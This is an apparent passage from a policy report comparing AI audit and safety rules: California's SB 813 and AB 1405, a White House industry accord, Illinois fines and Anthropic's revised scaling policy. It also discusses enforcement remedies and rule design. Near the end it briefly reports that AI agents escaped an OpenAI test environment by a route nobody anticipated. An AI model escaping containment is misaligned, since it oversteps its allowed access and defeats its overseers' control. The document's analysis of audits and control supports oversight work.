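An earlier version of SB 813, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in July 2026, came closer to creating one. Under that version, a state commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. The final law drops the commission and requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". Working groups will help the agency identify standards, and organizations applying for approval will propose their own metrics and methods. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the result a voluntary framework.

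A companion law regulates the auditors. From January 2029, auditors must join a state register before they can sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must not review systems they helped to build, and they must list in each report what they could not examine. This last rule is valuable because it would show readers when an auditor had only API access. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the register.

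AB 1405 tells auditors to use widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". It mentions ISO and NIST only as examples of organisations whose standards an auditor might list. An auditor could reasonably conclude that no appropriate standard is available for a language model's behaviour and use its own method.

The register could also affect who does the work. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the scheme would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors covered that cost through registration fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small team of security researchers. Licensed accountants can also meet the law's independence and reporting rules by following their profession's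 standards. Yet in Westland's study, financial auditors were poor at identifying the weaknesses that led to hacking.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and to prevent them from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the work.

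According to the accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to establish standards, and the text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

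*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms partly as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. The accord sets no penalty for breaking a promise, but US consumer law forbids deceptive claims, and the Federal Trade Commission has applied that law to certificates. In 2014, TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle a complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it claimed to carry out. A company that falsely advertised a clean audit under the accord might face a similar complaint.

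None of these American texts names a technical standard against which an assessor could test a model:

| Text | Who has to act | What the auditor compares the company with | Technical standard named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers | The law's requirements and the developer's own framework | No |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and verifiers that seek its approval | Methods proposed by the verifier, and standards the agency has yet to identify | No |
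| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | No |
| White House accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | The company's own intentions for its controls | No |

### When the developer writes the rules

Auditing a company against its own commitments is a weak check because the company can change them, as Anthropic did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

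A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the most capable models may end up with the developers that take the fewest precautions. But any developer that isn't far ahead could make the same argument, so competition could lead all of them to drop the same promise. A rule that applied to all of them would remove this problem, at least where a government could enforce it.

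The Illinois law would not have prevented the revision. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor checks the developer's compliance with that new version. Publication lets customers and journalists notice what was removed, and an auditor could help by listing every commitment the developer had weakened since the last audit. A security benchmark doesn't have this problem, because a company that finds the root-login item inconvenient can record an exception but can't rewrite the CIS Benchmark.

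### Fines, lost sales, repairs and blocked releases

The consequence of failure matters as much as the wording of the rule:

| Consequence | Security example | AI example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Penalties for breaking the electricity standards | Illinois: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | A rich company may treat it as a business cost |
| Lost contract | No Cyber Essentials certificate, no UK contract | An agency can cancel a model contract under the 2025 order | It works only on companies that want that customer |
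| Repair plan with a deadline | FedRAMP has traditionally allowed 30 days for a high-risk flaw and 90 for a moderate one | The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk | Customers may keep using the faulty product meanwhile |
| Blocked release | The US drug regulator can refuse a connected medical device that lacks cybersecurity information | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model | It may not affect a model used only inside the company |

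The Illinois fines are small for the companies they cover. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.006% of revenue, while the EU's 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. If delaying a release by a month would cost $100 million in sales, a $1 million fine, even if certain, would not give the developer a financial reason to wait. The published audit may worry such a company more, since its customers and insurers can read it.

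Illinois auditors must recommend improvements where they find material deviations, but the Act sets no deadline for companies to make those improvements. FedRAMP's deadlines would be a better example to follow for most items in the specimen checklist. A company with a gap in its access logs could get 30 days to close it. Other faults should require immediate action. An operator shouldn't load a model whose signature fails verification, and a developer shouldn't keep running agents in a test environment that turns out to be connected to the internet.

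Blocking a release is the strongest remedy and the one that does the most harm if used wrongly. Even a model well within the limit in item 10 would sometimes fail the test by chance. A regulator should therefore allow one retest, done promptly and with new requests, before it blocks a release on statistical grounds, and should judge the model on the combined results.

### Exact rules or required outcomes?

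A prescriptive rule tells a company what to do, such as blocking every network address that isn't on a list. An outcome-based rule sets the result the company must achieve, such as keeping agents away from systems outside the test. Prescriptive rules are easy to verify because an assessor can try connecting to an unlisted address. Outcome-based rules last longer because they don't depend on a particular technology, but an assessor has to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough.

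The OpenAI test environment that the agents escaped from might have passed the sample firewall item. The outcome-based rule clearly covered the escape, but an assessor relying on it in June would have needed to think of the agents' route before the agents found it.

Some of the electricity professionals Sahin and colleagues interviewed wanted exact instructions for small companies, while Woods and Seymour doubt that requiring specific controls would reduce risk. For AI, *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision by regulators and probably moving towards more specific rules over time. Broad principles suit a field that changes quickly, but regulators need enough expertise to challenge a developer's judgement. Otherwise the principles leave most decisions to the developer, as the accord does.

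Under harmonised standards, the law sets the outcome and the standard gives one accepted way of achieving it. In AI, detailed rules would suit signatures, access logs and network limits, which are unlikely to change much in two years. For harmful requests and prompt injection, the law could require a measured limit and let an expert panel choose the test attacks.

Small developers have the most to gain from clear rules, but they can least afford expert audits. A $250,000 audit would take 0.05% of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, and 5% for a company with $5 million in revenue. Illinois exempts companies below the threshold from the audit, though any developer that trains a large enough model must publish a basic report on it and disclose critical incidents. The exemption is reasonable given the cost of an audit, but a small company can still give an agent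 access to patient records or a payment system.

Most small companies use a model that someone else trained, so they needn't repeat every test. The developer could pay for the behavioural tests and publish the results for an exact version and configuration. The small company would then check its own firewall, tool permissions and approval steps, which software could do at little cost. It would retest the model's behaviour only if it had retrained the model or given it new tools.
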